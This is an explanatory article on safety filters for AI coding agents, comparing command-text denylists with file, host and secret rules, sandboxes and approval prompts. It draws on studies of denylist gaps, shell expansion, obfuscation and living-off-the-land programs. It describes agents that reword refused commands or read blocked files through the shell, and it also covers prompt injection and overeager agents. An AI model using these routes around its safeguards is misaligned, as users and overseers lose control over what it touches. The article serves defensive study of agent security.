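# Guarding files, hosts and secrets instead of blocking commands in AI agent action filters

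## What does an agent action filter check?

A coding agent is a language model that does programming work on a computer. It reads and edits files, runs tests and installs software, sometimes for hours unattended. An action filter is any check that allows an action the agent proposes or attempts, refuses it, or refers it to a person. Many filters compare the text of a command with a list of patterns before the command runs. Others guard an object, such as a file, network host, credential or database, and act when a program tries to reach it. The difference matters because an agent can word the same action in many ways.

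### From a proposal to an open file

A language model only produces text. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that OpenAI's models can propose a tool call but cannot carry it out. The harness, which is the program around the model, runs the tool calls and returns the results. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

A harness usually offers two kinds of tool. A built-in tool does one fixed thing, such as reading a file, using code in the harness. The shell tool takes a command like those programmers type into a terminal and passes it to the shell, the program that interprets such commands. An agent can use the shell to start almost any program on the machine.

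Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, prints the record of one shell call in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent. The user has asked for a diagram in the project's README file, and the model wants to see the file first. It proposes `cat README.md`, where `cat` is a small program that prints a file's contents. The command then travels as follows:

1. The model writes a structured request with the name of the tool, the command, a working directory and an identifier. Nothing has happened on the computer yet.
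2. The harness reads the request and runs it, refuses it or asks the person. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, describes the model's reply at this point as "a request, not a decision".
3. The harness starts a shell and passes it the command. The shell splits the line into words, fills in variables and wildcards, and finds the program to start.
4. That program, now a running process with the user's own privileges, asks the operating system to open the file. The operating system grants the request or returns an error.
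5. The harness collects the output and adds it to the conversation under the same identifier. The model reads it and proposes the next step.

A check can sit at step 2 or step 4, and Anthropic and OpenAI document both kinds. In Anthropic's guide to isolating Claude Code, permission modes determine whether a call runs, and isolation restricts what a running command can access. OpenAI separates Codex's approval policy (when the agent must ask) from its sandbox mode (what the agent can technically do).

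At step 2 the harness has the command's text and perhaps the conversation around it, but not the command's effect, meaning what it will change or reveal when it runs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that builds a project containing a malicious dependency. The agent runs an ordinary build command, and a script inside the dependency reads the user's private login key and alters the shell's configuration. No reading of the command would reveal this. Even when there is no hidden script, the checker and the shell parse the command separately. *ParseGap* (2026) reports that in all eight production coding agents it tested, a checker parses the command with its own parser before the shell parses it again. The checker's verdict therefore rests on a prediction of what the shell will do.

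A check at step 4 doesn't have to interpret the command's wording, because a process is now trying to read a particular path or connect to a particular host. But the operating system has no record of what the user asked for, so the check can't distinguish a wanted edit of a file from an unwanted one. It also comes late, since earlier parts of the same command may already have taken effect.

### The three guardrails in current products

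Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, the open-source OpenCode, and the agents in two code editors, Cursor and VS Code with Copilot. They found three types of guardrail on file access.

Path policies cover the built-in tools. The harness implements these tools, so it can check the path in each call and allow the call, refuse it or ask for approval. Filters cover the shell tool by matching the command string against patterns. Sandboxes also cover shell commands, but they use the operating system to limit what a process and its child processes can reach.

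| Product | Built-in tool writes to a project file | Default filter rules for shell commands | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask | About 150 | Opt-in |
| Codex CLI | Allow | 120 | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allow | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask | 75 | Opt-in |
| Cursor | Allow | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask | 122 | Opt-in |

"Fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness offers to run it again outside.

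The rule counts in the third column are a poor basis for ranking the products, because the pattern languages differ and so does the amount of code behind each rule. Copilot's 122 rules take 5,600 lines of code, and Codex's 120 take 4,700. Claude Code's count is approximate because its rules are closed source. More importantly, a rule count measures how many wordings the developers anticipated, not how many harmful effects remain possible. Cursor ships no default rules but turns its sandbox on by default, which OpenCode, with its ten rules, cannot do.

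The guardrails also cover different routes to the same file. A path policy on the built-in reading tool doesn't restrict programs that the shell starts, and a shell sandbox can leave other tools unrestricted. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to its own shell tool, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Claude Code's built-in sandbox likewise restricts shell commands, while its file tools run directly on the host. The University of Vermont warns in its Claude Code guidance that a control on one route does not automatically cover the other.

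### Deny, allow and ask

Filters on shell commands generally sort them with three lists, which *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes in a common form. The harness refuses commands on the denylist and runs those on the allowlist without asking. Every other command is on the ask list and goes to an evaluator, typically the user.

The denylist takes precedence. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Codex uses the labels "forbidden", "prompt" and "allow" for commands that would run outside its sandbox, and it applies the most restrictive matching rule. Codex compares each rule's pattern with the start of the command's argument list, according to OpenAI's *Rules*.

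The ask list is meant to catch actions that nobody foresaw when writing the other two lists. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Chen and Lin conclude from this figure that the ask list largely becomes a second allowlist.

A high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless. If 93 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 93. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test of how often people catch the harmful ones. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. Developers on their own machines may well do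 better, since the testers in the study had none of their own work at risk and Anthropic was making the case for replacing the prompts, but they would have to do very much better before the ask list could count as a barrier.

Part of the problem may be what users are asked to approve. According to the same Anthropic article, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do read some requests. A plan describes what will happen, while a permission prompt shows a command. Zhong and colleagues point out that approving a short command that starts a script can authorise anything the script contains.

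Users also shorten the list of actions that need their approval so that they are interrupted less. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic had allowed every command that begins with `python`. Python is a general-purpose programming language, so such a rule allows nearly any action.

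Both companies now offer a second model to decide in place of the person. Anthropic's version became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. In an earlier evaluation on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, the classifier missed 17%. Unlike a pattern, such a model can take into account the user's request and the likely effect of a command, but it still decides at step 2, before the command takes effect.

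### Text rules and object rules

A text rule matches the written command. An object rule names an object, such as a file, and applies when a process tries to reach it. The two are easy to confuse because a text rule can also contain a file's name.

Chen and Lin take an example from a GitHub project. Its developers wanted to keep Claude Code away from `.env` files, where programmers commonly store passwords and access keys. They wrote six deny patterns, each pairing a common command for reading or searching text, such as `cat`, `head` or `grep`, with a wildcard expression for any name containing `.env`. The patterns check for one of six command words followed by certain characters, not for access to the file itself.

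Their formal definitions make the point precisely. A deny rule is a function

r : C × Aⁿ → {true, false}

where C is the set of available commands, A the set of possible argument strings and n the number of arguments. An operation, their term for an effect, is a function

o : S → S

from one state of the system (the contents of its files, say) to the next. The state S does not appear among the inputs of r. The rule can return "true" for a command that opens no secret, such as a search of the project's manual for the characters `.env`. And it can return "false" for a command that does open one, if the authors did not think of that command or if the program finds the file without the name appearing in the text.

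An object rule for the same purpose would block any attempt by the agent's processes to open those files. Zhong and colleagues describe such a rule on a path as governing every access, whatever command makes it. Whoever writes the rule must still identify the right files, but no longer has to list the programs that could read them.

The same line in a settings file can act as both kinds of rule, depending on where the harness applies it. Claude Code, for example, lets a user deny reads of a given path. When the model calls the built-in reading tool, the harness knows the path and opens the file itself, so the line works as an object rule. When the model proposes a shell command, the harness has to recover the path from the text. According to Anthropic's documentation, the rule then covers file commands that Claude Code recognises but not arbitrary programs that open files on their own, for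 which it directs users to the sandbox. The documentation also says that deny rules on shell commands cover the form of a command that Claude usually produces and are not "a security boundary around the program".

### Why an agent issues a harmful command

How much this matters depends on where the harmful command comes from. The simplest source is a mistake. In one of the 290 public reports of misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell expands a bare tilde to the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that instead.

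The second source is prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page or a project file. An attacker may then choose the wording of the command. Chen and Lin assume that the attacker knows the full denylist, which is realistic because projects often store the list in the same repository as their code.

The third is the agent's search for another route after a refusal. Trębacz and colleagues observe that an agent optimised to finish the user's task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome". Joshi warns that a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds. In several of the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, the harness refused a read through the built-in tool, and the agent then read the same file through the shell. This can happen without an outsider's involvement or any harmful intent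 by the agent.

Anthropic lists four causes, including honest mistakes, overeager behaviour and a model pursuing a goal of its own. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes beyond what the user would approve. Anthropic wrote that it was not then seeing models pursue their own goals in practice.

A text rule should work best against mistakes, because a mistaken command will often use the usual wording. It works less well against an attacker who can read the list of rules. A persistent agent can also get past it by rewording a refused command until no rule matches. Claude Code's auto mode tries to limit this by returning each denial with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to route around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops the model and asks the user what to do. This limits how many refused attempts an agent gets, but it doesn't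 stop an agent whose second wording matches no rule.

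## How can so many different commands have the same effect?

An agent can get the effect of a refused command in two ways. It can write the same command differently, because the shell rewrites the text before starting any program, or it can use another program that does the same job. Security researchers studied both methods long before coding agents existed, because human intruders use them to get past antivirus software and network monitoring.

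### What the shell does before it runs anything

The harmless command `ls *.txt` lists the text files in a folder, but the program `ls` never receives the asterisk. The shell first replaces `*.txt` with the matching names in the current folder, such as `notes.txt` and `plan.txt`, and then starts `ls` with those names. A checker that reads the command sees only the pattern, and the names `ls` receives depend on which files are in the folder.

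Bash, a shell common on Linux, does this kind of rewriting throughout. Its maintainer, Ramey, in *The Bourne-Again Shell*, compares it to a pipeline that transforms the text at each stage until a command finally runs. GNU's *Shell Operation*, a page of the Bash manual, gives the order. Slightly condensed, it is:

1. Bash reads the text and breaks it into words and operators. Quotation marks and backslashes determine where a word ends and which characters lose their special meaning. Bash also replaces aliases at this point, which are abbreviations that the user has defined.
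2. It parses the words into simple commands (a name followed by arguments) and compound ones, such as loops.
3. It expands the words, which means that it replaces variables, wildcards and similar expressions with what they stand for.
4. It sets up redirections, which connect a program's input or output to a file, and removes them from the argument list.
5. It executes the command.

Most of the distance between the text and the effect arises in the third step. Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, worked out this step in full. POSIX is the standard that defines a common core for Unix shells, and a formal semantics is a set of mathematical rules that fix what every program in a language does. Following the standard, they divide expansion into four stages with seven parts:

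- The shell replaces a tilde with a home directory, a variable with its value, a command substitution with the output of another command, and an arithmetic expression with its result.
- It splits the results into separate fields, normally at spaces.
- It treats each field as a possible filename pattern and fills in the files that match.
- It removes the quotation marks.

The shell determines which program to start only after that. According to a description hosted by Oregon State University, it takes the first remaining field as the command's name and the others as its arguments. The name can therefore come from an expansion, like any other word. The name alone doesn't identify a program. Ramey explains that if Bash has no function or built-in command with that name, it looks for a file with that name in the directories listed in a variable called PATH. The same name can therefore start different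 programs on two machines, or on one machine before and after someone changes PATH.

Greenberg and Blatt write σ for the shell's state, which includes its variables, aliases, function definitions and current folder. If w stands for the words as written and f for the fields that come out, expansion has the form

(σ, w) → (σ′, f)

The state appears on both sides because expansion can change a variable. A text rule receives w, while the program receives f. In any one state, many different w produce the same f, because expansion removes quotation marks and replaces variables with their values. The same w can also produce different f in different states.

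A filter could try to do the expansion itself before matching. One obstacle is that expansions can contain quoted text and further expansions, which the POSIX text published by The Open Group requires the shell to process recursively. Classical regular expressions, the usual language for patterns, cannot match structures nested to arbitrary depth, so the filter needs a parser.

Command substitution is harder for a filter to handle. In Greenberg and Blatt's rules, the shell starts a copy of itself to run the inner command, waits for it to finish, replaces the substitution with the output, and continues expanding. Expanding one command can therefore mean executing another, which may need expansion itself. To get the final words, a filter would have to run the inner command, which is part of what it is supposed to check. It would also need the exact state the shell will have at that moment,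 which an earlier command on the same line may change.

A parser that is right for one shell can be wrong for another. Greenberg and Blatt ran the 418 tests in the official POSIX suite that don't depend on language settings. Bash failed 4, and the other four established shells that could run the suite each failed between 20 and 35. The POSIX standard also leaves some behaviour open. When a loop calls a function that contains a `break` command, most shells continue the loop, but zsh and the old version of Bash on Apple's computers leave it.

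Everyday commands rarely touch these corner cases, but anyone trying to get past a filter can use them deliberately. The filters in coding agents also use their own parsers, which causes the mismatches reported in *ParseGap*. Expansion can go wrong even without an adversary. Greenberg and Blatt cite a script in the game platform Steam that wiped users' hard drives because its programmers had misunderstood expansion.

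### Detecting that a command is disguised

Outrata, Polak and Kopp of Cisco (2024), in *Command-line Obfuscation Detection using Small Language Models*, use "obfuscation" for changes to a command's syntax that don't affect its execution. Simple kinds change letter case, insert extra spaces or add characters that the interpreter ignores. More elaborate kinds encode the command or split it into pieces that the shell reassembles at run time. The traditional defence is a signature, a pattern that matches one known malicious command. Outrata and colleagues call writing signatures for these techniques "prohibitively difficult" because an attacker can combine them endlessly.

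An alternative is to look for signs of disguise in general. In 2017 Bohannon and Holmes did this for PowerShell, Microsoft's shell and scripting language, in *Revoke-Obfuscation*. Bohannon had already written a widely used tool for obfuscating PowerShell. They gathered more than 408,000 PowerShell scripts. Their detector uses PowerShell's own parser to turn a script into a syntax tree, which records how the parts of the script fit together. It then computes thousands of statistical features from the tree and feeds them to a logistic regression, which combines them using learned weights to estimate the probability that the script is obfuscated. Outrata and colleagues consider the detector powerful, but note that it works only for PowerShell and that building a tree for every command takes too much computation on a large network.

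Their own detector is a small language model that reads the command line directly and covers five programs that come with Windows. They trained it to classify commands using about 540,000 randomly sampled ones that they treated as harmless, 52,500 that they had obfuscated with public tools, and 1,500 real obfuscated ones. On the test set, it caught 99.9% of the obfuscated commands and wrongly flagged about 5 of the 130,045 harmless ones.

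About one command in eleven in the test set was obfuscated, but Outrata and colleagues put the figure on real networks near one in 300,000. At that rate, 24 million commands would contain roughly 80 obfuscated ones, while a false alarm rate of 5 in 130,045 would produce about 920 false alarms. The actual result was similar in scale. Over three days and 24 million commands, the model flagged 769, of which 583 were not obfuscated, 148 were obfuscated but harmless, and 38 were malicious. Its precision, the share of alarms worth raising, was 5%.

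The researchers then trained the model further on about 1,700 hand-labelled commands, mostly from this output. On four new days of data, it flagged 91 commands, of which 64 were malicious, a precision of 70%. They labelled only the commands it flagged, so they couldn't count the malicious ones it missed.

Of the 186 commands in the first live test that really were obfuscated, four in five were harmless. Ordinary software sometimes produces command lines full of escape characters and variables. In the second round of training, Outrata and colleagues labelled harmless obfuscated commands "nothing to report". This made the detector much more useful to a security analyst, but it now looks for commands that resemble the obfuscated attacks in its training data, rather than for obfuscation in general. A harmful command in plain wording contains none of the obfuscation that such a detector relies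 on.

*ClawGuard* (2026) applies the idea to agents. Its filter scans each shell command for command substitution, odd mixtures of quotation marks, heavy use of backslashes, and the instruction that makes a shell run text as code. It rewrites the command into a standard form for its other rules and rates its obfuscation as none, low, medium or high. Commands rated medium or high go to the user for approval. This is a reasonable fallback, because the filter can refer an unfamiliar trick to a person without having to decode it. However, command substitution is a normal part of shell programming, so legitimate scripts will also raise the rating. The user also has to work out what the command does, which is harder when it is disguised.

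### Working out what the command does

Recovering the meaning of an obfuscated script is a separate task from detecting the obfuscation, and the most accurate method is to run the script. *PowerPeeler* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes use of the fact that an obfuscated script has to undo its own disguise before it can do anything else. It modifies the PowerShell interpreter to record the result of each expression as the script runs and replace the disguised piece with that result. In a test on 4,264 script files and 381 command lines selected from 1.7 million malicious samples, PowerPeeler recovered 95% correctly, against 46% for the next best tool. The older tools mostly work from the script's text, and fail on variables and loops because they lack the values that exist only while the script runs.

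A malware analyst with an isolated machine can run the script with little risk. A filter that must decide before the command runs can't use this method unless it has a disposable copy of the agent's environment, including the files and network services the command would use. PowerPeeler also works only on self-contained scripts.

Language models might be better at analyzing a script without running it, since they can reason about code. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (Kim, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 634 real malicious scripts. The model had to list the web addresses, domains, IP addresses and files that each script uses, which security teams call indicators. Two experts had worked through every script and kept only indicators whose value the script's text fully determines. The best overall F1 score, which combines the share of answers that were right with the share of indicators found, was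 65.4 out of 100. The best tool based on fixed patterns scored 22.4.

How the script stores the indicator made a large difference. The table gives the share of indicators that the two leading models found.

| How the indicator appears in the script | Indicators | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written out in full | 858 | 91.7% | 89.4% |
| In pieces, one step to reassemble | 230 | 90.9% | 88.3% |
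| Encoded, one step to decode | 85 | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Two standard steps | 156 | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Three or more standard steps | 21 | 19.0% | 23.8% |
| Built by logic specific to the script | 1,230 | 35.4% | 46.1% |

The row for three or more steps has only 21 cases, but the last row is the largest group and shows a clear drop. Stronger models will probably raise these numbers, and models with tools for decoding text should do better still. When Kim and colleagues gave a small model string utilities and extra training, its precision rose from 31% to 48%. But the benchmark leaves out every indicator that depends on the machine's state or on external data. Even a stronger model would not recover those, because the information isn't in the script.

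Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behavior. The shell is a full programming language, so this limit applies to filters that check shell commands. A filter can still refuse every command it cannot analyze, but it will then block some legitimate work.

### Other programs that do the same job

Even if a filter could undo every disguise, it would still let through a plainly written command that uses a program nobody had thought to list. Intruders often work this way, a practice known as living off the land. The NSA's *Combatting Cyber Threat Actors Perpetrating Living Off the Land Intrusions* (2024) explains that they use tools already on the system rather than bringing in malicious code.

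Two public catalogues, GTFOBins for Unix-like systems such as Linux and LOLBAS for Windows, list programs suited to this. StefanBatory's summary, in *GTFOBins*, lists some of the functions that the catalogue uses to group its entries, including reading a file, uploading, downloading and opening a shell. One entry under reading a file is a file compression program. Its developers have no fault to fix, since the program must read a file to compress it, but someone listing "commands that read files" may easily overlook it.

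Even a specific goal can be reached in many ways. In a reverse shell, a compromised machine connects out to an attacker, who can then type commands on it. At least 30 legitimate Linux applications can set one up, and some tools generate new variants (*Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells*, 2024). *SoK* (van Nielen, Oliveri and colleagues, 2026) documents 72 techniques for staying on a Windows machine after the first infection.

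Estimates of how common living off the land is vary widely, largely because they count different things. *Survivalism* (Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero et al., 2021) examined nearly 32 million samples of Windows malware and found the techniques in 9.4% on average, and in 26.3% of samples from advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups that often work for governments. The security company Bitdefender analysed 700,000 security incidents and reported in The Hacker News (2025) that 84% of major attacks used the techniques. *Survivalism* counted malicious files, so it may miss intruders who rely wholly on the system's own tools and leave no such file. Bitdefender counted attacks, but its article also promotes a product that restricts these tools, so the 84% is not a figure to rely on heavily. Both sources still suggest that the more capable attackers use these techniques often.

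In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL*. The web version from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) warns that state-sponsored groups from China and Russia use living-off-the-land (LOTL) techniques to remain inside critical infrastructure. It draws partly on investigations of real intrusions, including one in which the intruders had long-term access to the victim's network. Industrial Cyber's *Transnational cybersecurity agencies publish joint guidance on identifying, mitigating living-off-the-land techniques* reports that weaknesses in network defence make malicious activity hard to tell from legitimate behaviour, even in organisations with mature security.

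Defenders on a company network can look for unusual behaviour. Bitdefender's product, for instance, learns a baseline of normal behaviour and blocks tools when their use departs from it. An accountant's computer that suddenly starts a debugger is worth investigating. Unusual behaviour is a much weaker signal with a coding agent, because its ordinary work is running the tools it finds on a developer's machine, in combinations that change with every task. When its usual way of reading a file fails, the user would often want it to try another program.

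### Microsoft's block list

Windows application control lets an administrator allow only approved programs to run. It checks the program that is about to start rather than the text someone typed, so changing the spelling of a command doesn't affect it. Microsoft still has to publish a denylist to go with this allowlist.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's alert *Microsoft recommended block rules* (2019) describes these rules as a list of applications that an attacker could use to get round an allowlist. The applications are legitimate, and some come from Microsoft. An early version of the list includes debuggers and `bash.exe`, the Windows program that starts Bash. An administrator who approves one of these programs also approves, in effect, any code it can be told to run.

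Microsoft credits the reports behind the list to members of the security community, who "continuously collaborate" with it. The list has grown over time. The early version has nothing between `addinutil.exe` and `bash.exe`, while the May 2022 version, which BornCity's *Windows Defender Application Control* (2022) reproduces, includes a tool for compiling websites there. According to Microsoft, Australia's government security rules make the list a requirement separate from application control. Microsoft's *Application Control for Windows* now links to the list under the title "Applications that can bypass App Control and how to block them".

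Few organisations are better placed than Microsoft to maintain such a list. It makes the operating system and many of the programs on the list, and outside researchers send it what they find. Yet it still adds entries after somebody discovers a new use for an old program. A developer who writes a denylist for one project's coding agent has none of these advantages.

Microsoft recommends blocking these applications unless the administrator's "use scenarios explicitly require them". That exception weakens the list for programmers in particular, because they and their agents need debuggers, compilers and shells.

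### One permitted program, many effects

The same program can also have different effects depending on its arguments. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) describes generating training examples for a reverse shell detector, including a pair that both use the networking utility `socat`. In the harmful example, the arguments tell `socat` to connect to a remote machine and start a shell for whoever is at the other end. In the harmless one, they tell it to receive data and send the same data back, which is a normal way to test a connection. A rule based only on the program's name would have to either block the connection test or allow the reverse shell.

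To match the arguments as well, whoever writes the rules has to understand each program in some detail, because every program has its own conventions for arguments. The arguments are again text that the shell expands before the program receives them.

A command's effect can depend partly on things outside the command. Many programs read a settings file when they start, and a setting can name another program to run. Environment variables, which an earlier command may have set, can also change a program's behaviour. A command that runs a script may contain only a file name, because a shell script, as Ramey describes it, is a file of commands that a new copy of the shell interprets. The build with the malicious dependency and users' blanket permission for `python` commands are both examples of this.

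Chen and Lin's definition of an effect o, as a function on the system's state, makes it possible to say exactly what goes wrong. Count what the agent has read as part of the state, and write run(w, s) for the state that results from running the text w in state s. The wordings that produce effect o in state s are then

D(o, s) = { w : run(w, s) = o(s) }

A perfect text rule against o would match every member of this set and nothing else. The catalogues of programs and the obfuscation techniques show how large the set can be, and it also changes with s. Suppose w belongs to D(o, s₁) but not to D(o, s₂). Then no pattern is right in both states, because one that matches w blocks a harmless command in s₂, and one that doesn't match w misses a harmful command in s₁.

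For example, the text of the command that runs a project's tests stays the same, but its effect depends on the current contents of the test files, which a coding agent may edit repeatedly.

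## How often do filters on command text fail in coding agents?

The share of agent sessions in which a harmful command gets past a text filter is unknown. Researchers have instead tested filter rules for gaps and collected public reports of agents that did damage. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a literature review, lists only two papers that examine whether protections already in use work. *CMDNEEDLE* (Chen and Lin, 2026) tested 1,709 denylists from GitHub and found gaps in most of them. The other paper, by Zhong and colleagues, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files.

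Another version of the denylist paper is titled *One Goal, Many Commands*, and the study's tool is called both CMDNEEDLE and ShellSieve. The number of denylists is 1,709 throughout, except in one sentence of the introduction that gives 1,731.

### What counts as a gap

Chen and Lin define a gap in terms of deny rules and operations (changes to the system's state). A denylist L is a set of deny rules, and it blocks a command if any rule returns true.

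Write c(a) for the command c with the arguments a. L blocks an operation o on a given computer if it blocks at least one c(a) that performs o. The block can then be full or incomplete:

- L fully blocks o if, in addition, every c(a) on that computer satisfies: c(a) performs o ⇒ L blocks c(a).
- L incompletely blocks o if, in addition, some c(a) on that computer performs o and L does not block it.

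The paper's formula for a fully blocked operation has a stray negation before its last term. Read literally, it would require the list to block none of the commands that perform the operation. The sentence after the formula gives the intended meaning, which is the one stated above.

For example, the six rules that one project wrote for its `.env` files stop some programs from printing those files but miss other programs that can print them.

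In their definitions, Chen and Lin infer what each list's author wanted from what the list already blocks, because they did not interview the people who wrote the 1,709 lists. They argue that someone who cares about an effect will block at least one command that produces it, and will otherwise keep the list short so that it doesn't hinder work. This is convincing for the `.env` rules, whose purpose is plain, but less so for a rule against recursive deletion, whose author may not mind if the agent deletes a single file. It is even less convincing for lists that block programming languages. Chen and Lin treat running code as a way of producing file effects, not as an operation in its own right, so they count a rule against Python as an attempt to block several file operations. Its author may only have wanted to stop the agent from running scripts that nobody had read. Misreadings like these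 would make more lists count as incomplete.

The definitions also take no account of harmless commands that a list refuses. A list that refused every command would fully block every operation.

### How the search worked

The study covers seven operations on files: reading (printing the contents), writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions, and changing the owner or group. It leaves out network operations, such as uploading a file, because testing them would have required simulated servers.

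The reference machine was a standard Debian Linux image. For each program on it, Chen and Lin ran the same procedure:

1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the program's help text, its manual page and its entry in GTFOBins, if it had one. The model proposed arguments with which the program might perform one of the seven operations by itself, without help from other commands.
2. The pipeline created fresh test files containing a random token and ran the proposed command in a sandbox. It then checked the result. A command passed as a way of reading a file only if the token appeared in its output, and as a way of copying only if the target file existed afterwards with the same contents.
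3. If the command failed, the model received the error messages and could revise its proposal, up to five times.

The programs named in the denylists went through the same steps, but the list also had to block the proposed command. This identified the operations each list blocks. The pipeline recorded a gap if a program outside a list could perform an operation that the list blocks.

Running every command is the best feature of the design. Language models often propose options that a program doesn't have, and a second model used to check the proposals might make the same mistake. When the command is run, a made-up option fails the test. The checks ignore warnings and error codes, which is reasonable because a command can print a password before it reports an error.

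Chen and Lin call their figures a lower bound because the model can overlook commands that would work. The whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model use, so an attacker could afford to run such a search against a published list. The list's maintainers could also run one before relying on the list.

Chen and Lin also assume that the filter reads each command correctly, which excludes every gap caused by disguised wording. Filters often misread commands. *GuardFall*, Adversa AI's survey of eleven popular open-source agents as of May 2026, found that ten left the step from agent to shell exploitable and only one had a sound guard.

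### Most lists were incomplete

The lists came from the settings files of public projects: 1,000 for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode and 136 for Codex. Together they held 13,332 rules, or about eight per list. More lists blocked deletion than any other operation.

For each operation, Chen and Lin took the lists that blocked it at all and calculated the share that did so incompletely. That share ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%, depending on the operation. (The *Balkanization* review attributes the range to different classes of bypass, which is a misreading.)

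The share never fell below 46.2% for any operation when broken down by agent, or below 44.4% when broken down by popularity. Projects with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub had the lowest share for four of the seven operations, but only 11 of the 1,709 lists came from such projects, so this is weak evidence that well-known projects write better lists. About 95% of the lists came from projects with fewer than 100 stars, many of which may have put little effort into their rules. The sample also has no lists from developers' home directories, since those don't normally reach GitHub.

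Chen and Lin then counted how many commands the authors would have to add to close the gaps:

| Operation | Fewest additions | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Write | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Create | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Delete | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Change owner or group | 7 | 11 | 12 |

Closing every operation that a list blocks would take 180 additions on average and up to 603 for some lists.

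The unit of these counts is not entirely clear. Chen and Lin's comparison of programs that perform one operation with those that perform several covers only 144 programs, fewer than the 217 additions for reading alone. The 217 may include several ways of calling the same program.

Even so, the rows differ in how practical a complete denylist would be. Few programs change a file's permissions, so someone could realistically list them all, at least on one known machine. Far more programs read files, since most get their input that way. Denying them all would block much of what a coding agent needs for its work, and someone would have to check the list again whenever new software was installed.

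A reader could object that the headline figure counts a list as incomplete even if it misses only one command. In the table, some lists for changing permissions were only one command short, so the objection has some force there. It has very little for reading, where even the best incomplete list was 200 commands short.

### Why authors leave commands out

Chen and Lin tested three explanations for the gaps: the people who write the lists don't know about the missing programs, they leave useful programs off on purpose, or they don't realise what a familiar program can do.

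To test the first explanation, they ranked programs by their popularity among Debian users and used logistic regression to estimate how the probability of getting past a denylist changes with popularity. Less popular programs were more likely to get past. The relationship was strong for reading, writing and creating files, but popularity made almost no difference for deletion. Popularity is only an indirect measure of what a particular author knows, but the result is consistent with developers listing the commands that come to mind.

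The evidence for deliberate omission is weaker. Programs that perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, against 281 for programs that perform only one. The difference had a p-value of 0.006 and a Cliff's δ of 0.30, a small effect by the convention the paper cites. Chen and Lin take this as support for the idea that list authors spare versatile programs because they want the agent to use them. But the counts add up gaps across all seven operations, so a program that can read, copy and write has three ways to get past a list, while one that only reads has one. Versatile programs would therefore have higher counts even if no author had thought about them. Some authors surely do leave useful programs off their lists on purpose, but this test doesn't show how many.

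Chen and Lin reject the third explanation. They took each program's apparent purpose from its TLDR page, a short community-written summary of the program's most common uses. If hidden abilities were the main problem, programs should get past the lists more often when their page does not mention the operation. Instead, across all operations, 40.1% of programs whose page mentions the operation were confirmed gaps, compared with 5.7% of the rest. For reading, the figures were 45.0% and 15.3%.

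This rejection looks too strong. A program whose summary mentions reading files can nearly always read them, while many of the others can't, so the first group would have the higher rate even if filter authors were equally likely to overlook a capable program in either group. Chen and Lin also conclude that most of the missed programs advertise the ability openly, but the percentages alone don't establish that. If 100 programs mentioned reading and 500 did not, the same rates would give 45 missed programs in the first group and about 77 in the second. A fairer test would look only at programs that can perform the operation and check which ones filter authors left out. The data do show that many of the missing commands are openly documented, so obscure tricks don't account for all the omissions.

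### What a gap does and doesn't imply

The ask list or a sandbox may still stop a command that no deny rule matches. Chen and Lin's other example is Claude Code's auto mode, which has a built-in list of 19 commands that can run arbitrary code, including programming languages and shells. Auto mode sends these commands to a model for review rather than refusing them, even if the user's own allowlist would have let them through. Chen and Lin worked out the list's contents by experiment, found that it omitted a standard text-processing program that can also run arbitrary code, and reported this to Anthropic. The omission matters most when a user has already allowed that program, because no review then takes place.

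The percentages also don't describe how agents behave, because the pipeline compared programs with rules, without a coding agent trying to complete a task. A gap matters most against the attacker Chen and Lin assume, who knows the list and can dictate the commands the agent proposes. That attacker needs only one gap, so it is right to count a list as incomplete if it misses a single command. A developer who mainly fears accidents would find it more useful to know what share of likely mistakes the list catches, which the study doesn't measure.

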